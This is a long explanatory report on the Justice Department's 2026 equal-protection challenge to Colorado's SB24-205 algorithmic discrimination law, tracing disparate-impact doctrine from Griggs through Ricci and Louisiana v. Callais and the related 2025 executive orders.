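# The US Justice Department's equal protection complaint against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

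## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the legal terms of the dispute

On April 24, 2026, the United States moved to join a lawsuit that xAI, the artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk, had brought against Colorado's attorney general two weeks earlier. Its own complaint argued that Senate Bill 24-205 (SB24-205), a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It was unusual for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces anti-discrimination laws, to challenge one. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against state regulation of AI.

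In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that SB24-205 would require companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, and that it would exempt some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Both objections depend on the distinction between what the Constitution requires of governments and what statutes require of companies.

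### Equal protection, disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Protection Clause, part of the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, forbids any state to deny a person "the equal protection of the laws". It binds states and their cities, agencies and officials, but not private companies. A bank that turns away Black borrowers, for example, breaks federal lending and housing statutes, not the Constitution. The United States therefore had to argue that Colorado breaches the Clause by requiring or permitting an AI vendor to adjust its model for race, since the vendor itself cannot breach it.

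When a government sorts people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. When it sorts by sex, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show an important objective and means substantially related to it. For age or disability, the government needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Colorado's law covers a dozen characteristics, so a federal victory on race would not automatically extend to others, such as veteran status.

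Anti-discrimination statutes, which do bind companies, recognize two kinds of wrong. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion, as when a manager throws out applications from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one protected group and lacks adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended that result. A common reason for having both, given in *Disparate Impact* by the legal advocacy group Public Justice, is that many victims of discrimination have no evidence of what the decision-maker intended. The Equal Protection Clause reaches only intentional discrimination by government, so liability for disparate impact exists only where a statute provides for it.

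A hypothetical case shows how courts test for it. A logistics company in Denver with 400 employees buys a résumé screener from a software vendor. The screener was trained on records of past hires, and it marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Nobody entered anyone's sex into the system, but it passes 40% of men on to an interview and only 24% of women, because more of the women have taken time out to raise children.

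A rejected woman who sued under federal employment law would first have to prove the disparity and show that the screener caused it. The company would then have to show that the screener is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because its scores predict who does the job well. If it did, she could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the company's needs and that it refused to adopt, such as scoring recent skills instead of unbroken employment. The gap of 16 percentage points therefore does not by itself settle whether the screener is unlawful.

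### What SB24-205 covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) added preventive duties to these older ideas. Under its definition, algorithmic discrimination occurs if using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" and puts people at a disadvantage on a protected ground. The words "results in" mean that intent is not required. The protected grounds include race, sex, religion, genetic information, reproductive health, limited proficiency in English, and any other classification that state or federal law protects.

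The statute does not define "unlawful". On a natural reading, the word modifies "impact" as well as "treatment", so a difference in outcomes counts only if some other law already forbids it. The Denver company's 16-point gap would then be algorithmic discrimination only if the company would also lose under the three-step test.

Some features of the statute support a wider reading. It doesn't specify which law makes an impact unlawful or mention business necessity or less discriminatory alternatives, so a cautious company might treat any sizable gap as a risk. It also lists limited English proficiency, which most federal anti-discrimination statutes do not protect as such, and this fits poorly with a definition that only borrows existing law. A failed 2025 amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318*, would have redefined the term as AI use that results in a violation of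 existing anti-discrimination law. This may suggest that the 2024 wording reached further, or it may only have been a clarification of what its sponsor had meant all along. The narrower reading is stronger because the wider one gives "unlawful" no effect on "impact", though the drafters could have made the meaning clearer.

The definition excluded a company's testing of its own systems to find or reduce discrimination, and the acts of genuinely private clubs. A further clause, the diversity exemption, excluded some uses meant to widen a pool of applicants or customers. The second federal claim challenges this clause.

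Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the legislature defined by their use. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, meaning one with a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a person's final approval did not exempt a system. A screening tool that decided which applicants reached an interview was clearly high-risk. Calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, video games and chatbots whose use policy forbade discriminatory content were excluded unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

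### The duties of developers and deployers

In the Denver case, the vendor is the developer, a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The logistics company is the deployer, a business that uses a high-risk AI system. Both owed reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, though the vendor's duty covered only the uses it intended and contracted for. Reasonable care is a term from negligence law that means taking the precautions a careful company would take. A bad outcome alone does not prove that a company failed to take them.

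The vendor would have had to give the company documentation of the screener's foreseeable and inappropriate uses, the type of data it was trained on, its known limitations, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination, and how the company should monitor it. The vendor would also have had to publish on its website a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the vendor's own testing showed that the deployed screener had probably discriminated, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the vendor would have had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every known customer.

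The company had more duties. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to complete an impact assessment for the screener and repeat it every year, as well as within ninety days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to describe the screener's purpose, data, performance measures and monitoring, analyze whether it posed foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and record what the company had done to mitigate them. At least once a year, the company also had to review its use of the screener to ensure that it "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". If the company discovered that the screener had caused such discrimination, it had ninety days to notify the attorney general.

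The law would have required the company to tell applicants, before any decision, that it was using a high-risk system and for what purpose. If the company rejected a woman, it would have had to give her the principal reasons, including how much the screener contributed to the decision and the type and sources of the data it processed. She could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

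No provision set a permitted gap between groups or required the company to change its pass rates. A company that met these duties and any rules the attorney general adopted gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. SB24-205 therefore seems to regulate procedure, though its procedures were aimed at results. A company that measured the 16-point gap, could not justify it, recorded it in its assessment and did nothing would have had trouble keeping the presumption. The first federal claim is mainly about how much pressure this puts on a company to change its outcomes, and whether the company would have to look at race or sex to do so.

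The law exempted deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from having a risk management program, an impact assessment or a public website statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on to consumers any suitable assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to use reasonable care and give applicants the required notices. The law also treated insurers, and banks under comparable supervision, as compliant if they met separate rules that applied to them. The Colorado General Assembly excluded any obligation that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of a person", naming freedom of speech and of the press as examples. On its face, that phrase is broad enough to cover equal protection, though the statute does not mention it.

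Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The rejected applicant could not sue under it, but she could still bring any claim she had under other anti-discrimination laws, where the presumption of reasonable care would not have helped the company. A violation counted as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. SB24-205 set no penalty amount, but it was part of Colorado's general consumer protection statute, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defense if it could prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

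### A law its own state wanted to change

The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, and attached a letter explaining his doubts. He worried about how a patchwork of state rules would affect innovation, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported, and he counted on the law being improved in the long interval before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. The free-market R Street Institute's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret* also quotes his prediction in the letter of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI".

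The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the law's definition of AI could cover all software and that people could appeal any decision just because it went against them. Consumer advocates thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement provisions were very weak and its small-business exemption was much too broad. But he said the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

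Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law. In an open letter signed on June 13 (State of Colorado, 2024), they committed to narrowing the definition of AI, focusing the law on developers instead of the smaller firms that use their software, and replacing advance disclosure with investigation after the fact.

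Weiser's criticism stands out because he alone would have enforced the law and is the defendant in the federal case. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called SB24-205 "problematic" and asked legislators to delay it by a year if they could not fix it. He would have required deployers only to disclose that they use AI, without costly impact assessments, and he warned that policing so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. Three months later he told a conference that the law was "really problematic, it needs to be fixed" (Broadband Breakfast, *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State*, 2025). His objections concerned haste, cost and workability, and he did not suggest that the law violated anyone's right to equal protection.

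Rodriguez abandoned his 2025 amendment to the law when few of the interested parties backed it, and two competing bills in a special session that August failed over how developers and deployers should share liability, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Legislators could agree only on a delay, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the start of the duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without changing their substance.

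In October 2025 Polis convened a working group that met in private. According to The Sum & Substance, employers and technology firms in the group often clashed with unions and civil rights advocates. On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the members had unanimously agreed on a replacement for the law. A March version of the draft bill, the AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), does not define algorithmic discrimination, impose a duty of reasonable care or require impact assessments.

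Under the draft, the Denver company would have to tell applicants that it uses the screener, explain a rejection within thirty days, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and keep records for three years. It would have ninety days to cure most violations before facing penalties. If the screener discriminated, existing law such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act would govern, with fault divided between the company and the vendor according to each one's share. The draft also drops the diversity exemption. Polis had thus endorsed removing both features that the United States would challenge five weeks later.

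But the draft had no legal force. The legislature did not pass SB26-189, a narrower replacement, until May, and when the United States filed its complaint, SB24-205 was still due to take effect on June 30.

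## Disparate impact and equal protection in the courts, 1971 to 2026

The argument that a law against unequal effects can violate equal protection is older than the AI systems Colorado set out to regulate. It grew out of disputes over written employment tests. Like the Denver company's résumé screener, these tests rank people by score and can pass far more of one group than another.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

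Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, once kept Black workers out of every department except labor, where the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* recounts that in 1955 the company also began to require a high-school diploma for jobs outside the labor department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. After the Act passed, Duke Power stopped openly excluding Black workers from other departments but kept the diploma rule, and it added two aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect.

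In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Duke Power's tests did not measure the ability to learn or do a particular job at the company, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests continued to do satisfactory work in the better departments.

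Title VII did not mention disparate impact when the Supreme Court decided Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971. The justices still ruled unanimously for the Black employees, as Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* notes. The Court read Title VII to forbid practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

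Two Black applicants rejected by the District of Columbia police then argued that the Constitution contains the same rule. Recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a federal exam of vocabulary and reading, and Black applicants failed it four times as often as white ones. Nobody had shown that the score predicted job performance, though a study linked it to results in the training course. An appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard and ruled for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

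Justice Byron White wrote that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". A challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Unequal results can help prove that purpose, and sometimes they may be enough on their own, as when Black citizens never appear on juries. White was partly concerned that a constitutional rule against unequal effects would threaten a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on the poor, and therefore on the average Black person. He wrote that extending rules against unequal effects beyond existing statutes "should await legislative prescription".

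That phrase is useful to Colorado because White treated such rules as a matter for legislatures and did not suggest that adopting one would violate equal protection. But nobody in the case had raised that possibility.

In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Court clarified what counts as a discriminatory purpose. It upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men, because the state had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of that effect. Foreseeing an unequal result is therefore not enough to show intent. The ruling left unclear whether officials and employers have a discriminatory purpose when they change a policy to make its results more equal, since they do act because of the effect on a group.

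Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, partly to undo Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio, a 1989 decision that had made such cases harder to win. The Act sets out the three steps that the rejected woman's claim in Denver would have to follow. It also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, and since 1964 Title VII has included a provision that employers are not required to give preferences to correct a statistical imbalance. An employer could therefore be liable for a gap between groups that it could not justify, but could not adjust scores by race or sex to close it.

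For years, few lawyers saw a constitutional problem with disparate-impact law. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Civil Rights Act, Title VII* (2009), describes the earlier belief that the Constitution forbade only disparate treatment and that Congress could legislate against disparate impact. The comment dates the change in this belief to a case about firefighters.

### The New Haven exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop them. The firm interviewed officers and rode along with them, deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it surveyed the department about the work, and drew its written questions from sources that the fire chief had approved. Two of the three assessors on every oral panel belonged to minorities. The city charter required the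 department to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, so a candidate's rank mattered as well as a passing grade. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the results:

| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 10 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0 |
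| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | 7 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 2 |

Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. All the minority pass rates in New Haven were well below that threshold. The Denver screener's pass rate for women would also be well below it, because 24% is only 60% of the men's rate of 40%.

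The city's lawyer told its Civil Service Board that promotions based on these exams would be inconsistent with federal law. Frank Ricci, a firefighter with dyslexia, told the board that he had paid a neighbor to read the study materials onto tape and had studied eight to thirteen hours a day. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. After five meetings the board split 2 to 2, and the city threw out the exams and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued under Title VII and the Equal Protection Clause.

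The lower courts ruled for the city. They reasoned that wanting to avoid a test with racially unequal results was not an intent to discriminate, and that the city had treated everyone alike by discarding everyone's scores. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5 to 4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that even if the city wanted to obey the law, it had "rejected the test results solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defense.

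Kennedy then had to decide what could justify disparate treatment. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify it, or could do so only if the employer really was violating the disparate-impact rule. He rejected the first position because Congress had enacted both prohibitions and courts had to give effect to each, and the second because employers who had to be certain before acting would hardly ever correct a bad test. The city wanted a good-faith belief to be enough, but Kennedy thought that would encourage race-based decisions "at the slightest hint of disparate impact" and produce quotas in practice.

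Kennedy settled on a "strong basis in evidence" test, which requires an employer to have strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it intentionally discriminates to avoid a disparate impact. Title VII's text contains no such test, as FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decides the New Haven Firefighter Case* points out. He borrowed it from equal protection cases about governments that use race to remedy past discrimination.

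Even gaps that large did not meet the test, because a gap is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. But the city had turned down the consulting firm's offer of detailed information about the exams' validity. The witness it relied on most, a psychologist who ran a competing firm, had not studied the exams in detail, but called them reasonably good and suggested using the results.

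The city also argued that counting the oral exam for 70% of the total score instead of 40% would have made two Black candidates eligible for lieutenant and one for captain. But it had no evidence that this weighting was an equally good way to choose officers, and Kennedy added that changing the weights after seeing the scores could itself have illegally altered the results based on race.

His objection was partly about timing. Kennedy wrote that before an employer gives a test, Title VII lets the employer consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Once the employer has announced its criteria and candidates have spent months preparing, it may not discard the results because of race without that strong evidence. This distinction matters to anyone who builds an automated selection system, though an AI model that its developer keeps retraining has no single point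 at which design ends and use begins.

The Supreme Court did not reach the firefighters' constitutional claim because Title VII gave them the relief they wanted, and judges normally avoid a constitutional question if a statute can settle the case. Kennedy expressly left open whether "a legitimate fear of disparate impact" could ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution, so even an employer that met his new test could not be sure its actions were constitutional.

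### Scalia's question and the answers to it

Justice Antonin Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion in full but added that the Supreme Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are consistent with equal protection. The Justice Department relies on his reasoning in its first claim against Colorado.

Scalia started from Kennedy's premise that an employer who makes a decision because of its racial results is discriminating by race. He wrote that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales" and argued that they require such decisions when a disparate-impact violation would otherwise occur. The federal government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, so surely it may not order employers to do so. For that last step he cited Buchanan v. Warley, the 1917 decision that struck down a Louisville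 ordinance barring Black people from moving onto mostly white blocks.

He rejected in advance the defense that the law imposes no quotas, because an employer who designs its hiring practices to reach the same numbers still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". He also did not think the law could be saved by its benign purpose or its focus on groups instead of individuals. He took more seriously the argument that disparate impact is an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" employers who hide intentional discrimination. But he reasoned that an employer should then be able to win by proving good faith, and Title VII provides no such defense.

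No other justice joined this concurrence, and no court has to follow it. Scalia conceded that the question "is not an easy one" and wrote only that government compulsion of this kind would "seemingly" violate equal protection. *The War Between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection*, an article in the Cato Institute's Supreme Court review, took its title from his closing words and also treated the issue as one that Ricci had raised but not resolved.

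Scalia's argument is most vulnerable at its starting point. Suppose the Denver company learns that gaps in employment do not predict job performance and stops counting them. It makes the change because the old rule shut out women, but the new screener applies one standard to everyone and never considers an applicant's sex. A man who no longer gets an interview has lost an advantage that had nothing to do with the job. If the example involved race instead of sex, this would be the kind of decision Scalia considered discriminatory, but a defender of disparate-impact law would call it the removal of an arbitrary barrier.

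Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg defended the ban on disparate impact in a dissent that three other justices joined. She called the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact "twin pillars" of Title VII that advance the same objectives, and she found no hint of conflict between them in the statute or the precedents. She would have asked only whether New Haven had good cause to doubt its exams.

Her account fits a plainly bad test better than the common case, in which an employer cannot tell whether a court would accept its justification. The employer's cheapest protection against a lawsuit may then be to equalize results across groups. The temptation to do so depends on how hard a law makes it to justify a practice, which is why so much of the argument about Colorado concerns the meaning of "unlawful".

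In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), Richard Primus, a law professor whose earlier article on the subject Scalia had cited, set out three ways to read Ricci. On the general reading, any race-conscious effort to avoid a disparate impact is disparate treatment. If the same is true under the Constitution, disparate-impact law probably cannot survive. On the institutional reading, New Haven went wrong because it chose a race-conscious remedy on its own as a public employer, although a court that found a violation could still have ordered one. On the visible-victims reading, the city went wrong because it took an opportunity away from identifiable people who had studied and passed. If it had chosen a different exam beforehand, no particular firefighter could have said that he had lost a promotion.

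Only the general reading of Ricci is likely to invalidate disparate impact law. Kennedy's unqualified statement that the city acted because of race supports that reading. But his concern for the candidates' expectations and his tolerance of race-conscious test design are hard to explain unless visible victims mattered to him.

### Housing in Dallas and admissions at Harvard

Six years later, Kennedy sided this time with the Court's four liberals in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015). A Dallas nonprofit had complained that the state awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate-impact claims. Kennedy valued such claims partly because they can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised animus, a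 reason close to the evidentiary defense of disparate impact that Scalia had considered.

But Kennedy also warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would push agencies and developers toward quotas and raise serious constitutional questions, so he set limits. A plaintiff has to point to a policy and show that it caused the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" is meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. Defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest a policy serves, and the law should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A court that finds a violation should focus on ending the offending practice, and any further measures should be race-neutral if possible.

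In this decision, the Court interpreted a statute and did not rule on an equal protection challenge to it. Still, five justices explained how courts should apply disparate-impact liability, which would have been odd if they thought all such liability compelled discrimination. Their explanation suggests that the constitutional danger depends on how a law is designed.

By 2023, Kennedy had retired and the Court had six conservative members. That year, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering the race of individual applicants. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that college admissions are "zero-sum", so a benefit given to some applicants but not others necessarily comes at the others' expense. He also wrote that, outside higher education, the Court's precedents had recognized only two interests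 compelling enough to justify race-based government action: avoiding imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The Court repeated this list in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

Job interviews are often zero-sum too. If the Denver company interviews the same number of people and stops counting employment gaps against applicants, some men will lose interviews to women. But Harvard gave individual applicants credit for their race, and Roberts did not decide whether a school or an employer may choose a neutral criterion because of its effect on groups.

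The Court could have decided that question in February 2024, but it refused to hear a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school. Opponents argued that officials made the change to alter the school's racial makeup at the expense of Asian American applicants. An appeals court had upheld the new policy, and Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented from the Court's refusal to review that ruling.

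### Louisiana v. Callais

The Court decided Callais on April 29, 2026, five days after the United States filed its complaint against Colorado. The Justice Department had asked the Court to rule Louisiana's congressional map unconstitutional, while Weiser had joined other Democratic attorneys general in asking it to uphold the map.

The case centered on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids election rules that result in members of a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. Congress added this language in 1982, after the Court had declined to find liability without proof of discriminatory purpose. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and in 2022 a federal judge found that the state had probably violated Section 2 by drawing only one majority-Black district out of six. The legislature expected the judge to impose a map if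 it did nothing, so it drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters then sued the state for using race to draw it.

Louisiana was in much the same position as New Haven, but the challenge to its map was constitutional. For more than thirty years the Supreme Court had assumed, without deciding, that compliance with the Voting Rights Act could justify a race-based district. It had also assumed that a state needed only a strong basis in evidence for thinking that the Act required one. Alito, writing for six justices, now held that compliance with Section 2 can be a compelling interest, but only if courts interpret the section as requiring evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Interpreted that way, Section 2 had never required the second district, so the state had no compelling reason to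 use race and its map was unconstitutional.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* says this significantly narrows the circumstances in which voters can bring such challenges. A commentary in Just Security went further and called the new Section 2 a "mere restatement" of the constitutional ban on purposeful vote dilution. Alito denied that plaintiffs now have to prove intent, saying a strong inference of it is enough. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that his requirements turn an effects test into a purpose test, which Congress had rejected in 1982. She also cited earlier decisions that allowed Congress to ban voting practices with discriminatory effects without proof of intent.

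Callais strengthens the federal position against Colorado. Applying Scalia's argument to voting, Alito complained that lower courts had used Section 2 in a way that forced states to discriminate in ways the Constitution forbids. He also wrote that a law against "mere disparate impact" does not enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only intentional racial discrimination in voting. At least in voting, a state can no longer justify a race-based decision by citing a rule against discriminatory effects that reaches well beyond intentional discrimination.

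The parallel is limited because Alito's point about the Fifteenth Amendment concerns how far Congress may go when it uses its power to enforce that amendment. Colorado needs no such grant of power, because a state can regulate business under its general authority to make laws, as long as it respects constitutional rights. Louisiana had also sorted voters by race itself, whereas Colorado had not sorted anyone, so the United States had to argue that the state's law would make private companies sort people by race.

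The justices also narrowed Section 2 instead of striking it down. A court with doubts about SB24-205 might want to narrow it too, though federal judges have less freedom to reinterpret a state statute than a federal one.

### The law on April 24, 2026

When the United States filed its complaint, Callais was still pending. The rule of Washington v. Davis and liability for unjustified effects under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act were both settled. Under Ricci, an employer needed strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it could discard a test because of the race of the people who passed. A public university that gave applicants credit for their race would almost certainly lose in court.

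But the Supreme Court had left Scalia's question unanswered for almost seventeen years. It had not decided whether a statute that forbids unjustified disparate impact compels discrimination, or whether replacing one neutral criterion with another because of the racial results counts as a racial classification. The United States needed to win on both points and to show that SB24-205, which nobody had yet enforced, would push companies to choose criteria because of the racial results.

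## From executive orders to intervention, April 2025 to April 2026

The federal complaint combined two policies that began separately. In April 2025 President Donald Trump set out to end liability for disparate impact, and in July 2025 he began a campaign against AI rules he considered ideological or burdensome. Colorado's law, SB24-205, conflicted with both. But most of what he signed bound only federal agencies, and none of it changed the Colorado law.

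### The April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies' use of their existing powers, but it cannot repeal a statute or strike down a state law.

Trump declared that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution in an executive order of April 23, the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He wrote that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race", because they have to balance their numbers by race to avoid ruinous lawsuits. His reasoning was close to Scalia's in the New Haven case, but he treated the constitutional question as settled, though Scalia had conceded that it was not easy.

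He also described existing law inaccurately. He wrote that unequal outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination", but under Title VII, as the New Haven case showed, even a wide gap is only the first step in proving it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses him of fundamentally misunderstanding the law in its reply, *Trump's Executive Order*.

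The order took effect immediately within the executive branch. Trump revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of Justice Department rules against disparate impact in federally funded programs. He told every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any statute, and specifically cited Title VII's employment provisions. Officials had 45 days to review their pending cases and 90 days to review court orders they had won. The Leadership Conference interpreted the 90-day review as a push to ask judges to lift those orders.

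The text of Title VII and the Fair Housing Act did not change. The rejected applicant in Denver could still sue the logistics company over its screener, though she could expect less help from federal agencies.

In the order, Trump asked the attorney general to report on state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, and then to determine whether federal law overrides them or whether they have "constitutional infirmities that warrant Federal action". If so, the attorney general was to take "appropriate measures". The order does not mention AI, but its wording covers a state law against the unequal effects of AI systems. The department filed its complaint against Colorado a year and a day after Trump signed the order.

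### The Justice Department's own rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. Since 1966, the Justice Department's rules under Title VI had also barred its grant recipients, such as police forces, from using methods that had discriminatory effects.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed that ban in a final rule that took effect on December 10, 2025. It also removed a ban on certain employment practices that tend to discriminate, a provision that allowed and sometimes required affirmative action to overcome unequal effects, and references to discriminatory effects in its rule on where recipients may place facilities. The department skipped the customary public comment period, as the lawyer Willett points out in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability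 From Title VI*. The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its own rules, effective June 11, 2026.

The new rule did change the law, but only for recipients of the department's grants. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court had held that private parties could not sue to enforce the department's disparate-impact rules. Only the government could enforce them, so the new rule ended grant recipients' liability under those rules. It did not affect private employers' liability under Title VII or prevent states from passing stricter laws.

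Most of the department's case for the change was statutory. The Court had said in Sandoval that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and the department concluded that its rules could not reach further than the statute. It also made a constitutional argument, that a grant recipient may not know its results are unequal until it investigates, so it has to run an impact analysis to judge its legal risk and "is coerced to proactively consider race, color, and national origin". The department argued that the recipient may then treat people differently by race to change the results. It would make nearly the same argument about Colorado, this time concerning companies that use AI.

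In December 2025, however, the department only had to justify withdrawing its own rule. It cited "serious constitutional concerns" as a reason to read Title VI narrowly, and gave policy reasons that it considered sufficient by themselves. An agency may withdraw a rule because it doubts that the rule is valid, but to defeat Colorado's statute, the department would have to persuade a judge that its constitutional objection was correct.

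### From "woke AI" to Colorado

Trump's first order on bias in AI applied only to what the government buys. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), signed on July 23, he told agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that broke these terms and failed to fix the problem could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Trump also wrote that the federal government should be slow to regulate how private companies' models work.

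The order matters to the Colorado dispute mainly because it treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to accuracy. Trump defines DEI in AI to include outright discrimination and the suppression of facts about race or sex, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. His leading example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

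That month the administration also published AI policy recommendations, which did not bind Colorado. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) urged the federal government to keep AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws". The plan also called for removing references to DEI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, the National Law Review reported. SB24-205 gave companies that framework as a model for their own programs.

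Trump first singled out Colorado on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that AI companies could not win a global race under fifty different sets of rules, and that states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. His only example was Colorado's law, which he wrote might force companies to make their models "produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

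Trump left out the word "unlawful", which comes right before that phrase in the statute. Without it, the law seems to prohibit every difference between groups, and the pressure to distort results looks much greater.

The charge of false results also fits job applicants less well than it fits Vikings. A picture of a Viking can conflict with the historical record, but when the Denver screener scores an applicant, nobody yet knows how well she would do the job, and the records of past hires may be a poor guide. If the company stops counting employment gaps that do not predict performance, the scores become more accurate. Trump's point is stronger when a score does predict performance and a company alters it anyway to even out results between groups.

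Executive Order 14365 did not itself invalidate any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains. Trump instead gave several officials tasks with deadlines:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi did so on January 9, 2026.
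- The commerce secretary had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on that list would become ineligible for some of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
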